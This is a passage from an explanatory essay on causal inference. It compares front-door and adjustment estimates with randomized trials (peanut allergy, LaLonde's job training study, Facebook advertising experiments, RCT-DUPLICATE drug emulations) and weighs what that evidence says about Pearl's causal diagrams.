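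Breum and colleagues name two weak points. The antibodies may not capture the whole immune response, and peanut in the household, from other people's food, may affect both a child's antibodies and the allergy. They do not compare their estimate with the randomized result, but the comparison is instructive:

| | Allergic at age five, randomized groups | Front-door estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Eating peanuts | 3.2% | About 3% |
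| Avoiding peanuts | 17.2% | About 11% |
| Difference | 14.0 points | 7.8 points |

The front-door percentages were calculated from the published estimates and the overall allergy rate of about 10%. The formula matches the trial for children who eat peanuts but understates the risk for those who avoid them, so it gives little more than half of the benefit found in the trial. The trial measures the effect of being told to eat or avoid peanuts, whereas the formula estimates the effect of actually eating or avoiding them. But most families followed their instructions, and departures from them would normally make the randomized difference smaller than the effect of eating peanuts.

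The estimate has the right sign but is too small, and its confidence interval excludes the trial's result. If the antibodies reflect only part of the immune response, the formula leaves out part of the effect, which would produce such a shortfall. Lack of overlap could also contribute, because the formula requires data on children who ate peanuts but had the antibody levels typical of children who avoided them, and there were probably few.

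### LaLonde's comparison

Researchers have tested adjustment for measured variables much more thoroughly. The economist Robert LaLonde ran the first famous test, using a programme called the National Supported Work Demonstration. The programme admitted women on welfare, former drug addicts, former offenders and people who had dropped out of high school, and guaranteed those in the treatment group a job for 9 to 18 months (LaLonde, 1986). Because the organisers had assigned places at random, LaLonde knew roughly what the programme's effect was.

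He then replaced the randomized control group with people from two national surveys and checked whether standard econometric methods could recover that answer. The figures below are for men's annual earnings in 1978, after the programme, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars:

| Comparison group | Raw difference | After adjustment, including for earlier earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized controls | +$900 | +$700 |
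| Panel Study of Income Dynamics | −$15,600 | −$1,200 |
| Current Population Survey | −$8,900 | −$800 |

The men in the surveys were mostly in steady work and had earned far more than the trainees before the programme began. Adjustment removed 85–90% of the resulting error, but the original error was so large that the remainder still made a helpful programme look harmful.

Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reanalyzed LaLonde's data in 1999. They kept only trainees with an extra year of earnings records and used propensity scores to find similar survey respondents. The trial's estimate for this group was about $1,800, and their main estimates ranged from about $1,500 to $1,800. In 2005 Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd showed that the accuracy of these estimates depended heavily on which trainees were included. When they applied similar methods to LaLonde's original sample, or to another part of it,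 the errors were large again.

Guido Imbens and Yiqing Xu repeated the exercise with modern estimators in *LaLonde (1986) after Nearly Four Decades* (2024). Once they had restricted the data to trainees and survey respondents with similar measured characteristics, most methods gave similar answers, and in Dehejia and Wahba's sample these were close to the trial's. They then used the same methods to estimate the programme's effect on earnings in 1975, before it could have had any effect. The estimates often showed an effect anyway, so the groups still differed in ways that the measured variables did not capture. An analyst without the trial's results would therefore have had good reason to distrust even the accurate estimates.

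Glynn and Kashin cite a 1998 analysis of the job training trial they used. In it, James Heckman and colleagues found that matching came close to the trial's results only with detailed histories of people's employment and earnings.

### Advertising on Facebook

Adjustment can fail even with data as rich as Facebook's. In a 2019 paper, Brett Gordon and colleagues compared it with 15 large advertising experiments on Facebook, in each of which the company withheld an advertisement from a random group of users. To imitate an analyst without an experiment, the researchers ignored that group and compared users who saw the advertisement with similar users who did not. This comparison usually overestimated the advertising's effect, and in half of the experiments the estimated increase in purchases was wrong by a factor of three or more.

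Gordon, Robert Moakler and Florian Zettelmeyer followed this in 2023 with *Close Enough?*, which covers 663 experiments and more than 5,000 variables per user. They tried matching on propensity scores and double machine learning, a method that combines flexible models of treatment and outcome in the way doubly robust estimators do. The table gives the median increase that each method attributed to the advertising, for outcomes at three stages on the way to a purchase:

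| Stage | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Machine learning estimated the effects much more accurately than matching did, but it still overstated the median effect by a factor of about three to five. Facebook's system uses what people are doing at the time to predict who will respond to an advertisement, and shows it to them. People who are online more that day also have more chances both to see an advertisement and to buy something. Adjusting for thousands of variables about a user does not block these back-door paths if the variables leave out the user's intentions at that moment.

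LaLonde's experimental and survey-based estimates covered the same trainees and programme, and each Facebook comparison covered the same advertisement and users. The errors are therefore hard to attribute to anything except poor adjustment.

### Drug trials and insurance records

The most encouraging evidence comes from medicine. RCT-DUPLICATE, a project led from Harvard Medical School, used US insurance claims to imitate 32 drug trials. For each trial, the team looked for patients who met its entry criteria as nearly as possible, identified those who started one drug or the other, matched them on propensity scores and followed them for the same outcome. Shirley Wang, Sebastian Schneeweiss and colleagues reported the results in 2023:

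| | All 32 trials | 16 closely imitated | 16 less closely imitated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between trial and database estimates | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Same direction and statistical significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |

The database estimate fell inside the trial's 95% confidence interval for 66% of all the trials and for 88% of those the team had imitated closely. Agreement thus depended on whether the records allowed researchers to ask the same question as the trial. But the team separated out the closely imitated trials only after the main analysis, so the contrast is weaker evidence than if the team had predicted it.

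Rachel Heyard and colleagues (2024) looked for the specific differences that mattered. Three of them accounted for most of the disagreement beyond chance:

- Treatment in the trial began in hospital, where insurance claims do not record individual drugs.
- The trial made patients stop a drug they had been taking, which doctors would rarely do in ordinary practice.
- The drug took a long time to work, and ordinary patients often stopped taking it before then.

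The project's success does not extend to every use of medical records. The team picked trials that seemed feasible to imitate, and many compared two drugs for the same condition. When doctors choose between similar drugs, the patients who get each one are often similar, so there is less confounding to remove than in a comparison of treated and untreated patients.

### Why disagreement may not mean confounding

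As Heyard's list suggests, a trial and an observational study can give different results even when both are right. Suppose a drug prevents ten deaths per 100 severe cases and two per 100 mild cases. A trial in which 80% of the patients are severe cases will show 8.4 deaths prevented per 100 patients. A perfectly adjusted analysis of records in which only 20% are severe will show 3.6. The results can also differ because of dose, length of follow-up, the definition of the outcome or adherence, since nurses in a trial remind patients to take their pills.

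Chance also produces more disagreement than people expect. Suppose that both estimates are unbiased, concern the same effect and have equal standard errors. Their difference has a standard error √2 times as large, so the database estimate will fall inside the trial's 95% interval only about 83% of the time. RCT-DUPLICATE should therefore be judged against a standard between 83% and 95%, depending on how precise the database estimates are. By this standard, 66% is a moderate shortfall and 88% is about as high as could be expected.

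Researchers can remove some of these ambiguities in advance. LaLonde's design does this by keeping the treated group and replacing only the controls. In RCT-DUPLICATE, researchers have to find new patients for both groups, so a failure might have any of several causes. But the design covers many treatments and resembles what an investigator with a database would do in practice.

### Why agreement may not validate a diagram

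The job training study is the clearest example of an estimate agreeing with a trial even though the causal diagram was incorrect. Glynn and Kashin believed that attendance was confounded with earnings, yet the front-door estimate was close to the trial's result. The confounding may have been weak, or another error may have offset part of it. In a drug study, for example, if unmeasured illness made the drug look three points worse than it was and a badly recorded outcome made it look three points better, the errors would cancel and the estimate would match the trial's result.

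Diagrams that imply the same formula also predict the same effect, so a trial that measures only that effect can't distinguish between them. In the hospital example, a trial that confirmed the ten-point gain would count against the diagram in which severity is a consequence of treatment, but it could not show whether severity affects treatment directly or only through how ill the patient looks.

Agreement with a trial in one observational study does not guarantee agreement in the next. Most of the trials in RCT-DUPLICATE had already reported their results, whereas investigators turn to observational data mainly when no trial exists. Treatments that lack trials, such as smoking or a change of diet, are often ones people choose for strong personal reasons, and confounding is likely to be worse in those cases.

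### How much of this evidence concerns Pearl's framework

Hardly any of the comparisons between adjustment and trials test what is distinctive about Pearl's work. LaLonde published his comparison in 1986, nine years before Pearl's paper on causal diagrams. The online chapter *Unconfoundedness* traces the modern form of adjustment to the statistician Donald Rubin, and describes labour economists at Princeton as sceptical even then that it could remove selection bias by itself. The advertising and insurance studies use machine learning and propensity scores, which also come from Rubin's tradition. All of these studies assume ignorability and estimate the adjustment formula.

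Pearl's back-door theorem states when that formula is correct. It applies only when the analyst has measured the confounders, so the Facebook results do not contradict it and the good results with insurance records do not confirm it. The insurance results show that for some pairs of drugs the measured variables were nearly sufficient.

These studies could have tested whether drawing a diagram helps investigators choose better variables, but they did not. Such a test would require giving the same data to analysts who use diagrams and analysts who don't, then comparing both sets of answers with the results of a trial. A diagram might have helped the Facebook analysts avoid adjusting for a collider among their 5,000 variables, but it could not have supplied a record of what users were about to buy.

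The front-door studies are a more direct test, since the formula is Pearl's. In the two with a randomized benchmark, the method did well for job training, where its assumptions were doubtful, but found about half of the benefit in the peanut trial. Pearl deserves only part of the credit for the job training result, because evaluators of employment programmes were already using applicants who did not take part as a comparison group in the 1960s. His formula shows when that comparison gives the right answer and extends it to cases where people can receive M without choosing X. None of these studies needed do-calculus to find a formula that the two criteria could not supply, so they don't show how useful that ability is in practice.

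The literature on diagrams now has several of the empirical examples that Imbens found missing. To find more, Bellemare and colleagues recommend looking for cases in which people choose X and then an algorithm, the weather, an error in a criminal background check or something else outside their control determines M. Some of these cases would also allow a proper test. For instance, a ride-hailing company could randomly choose which trips are open to sharing, keep the fares the same, and see whether tips fall by 0.8 or 6.3 points.
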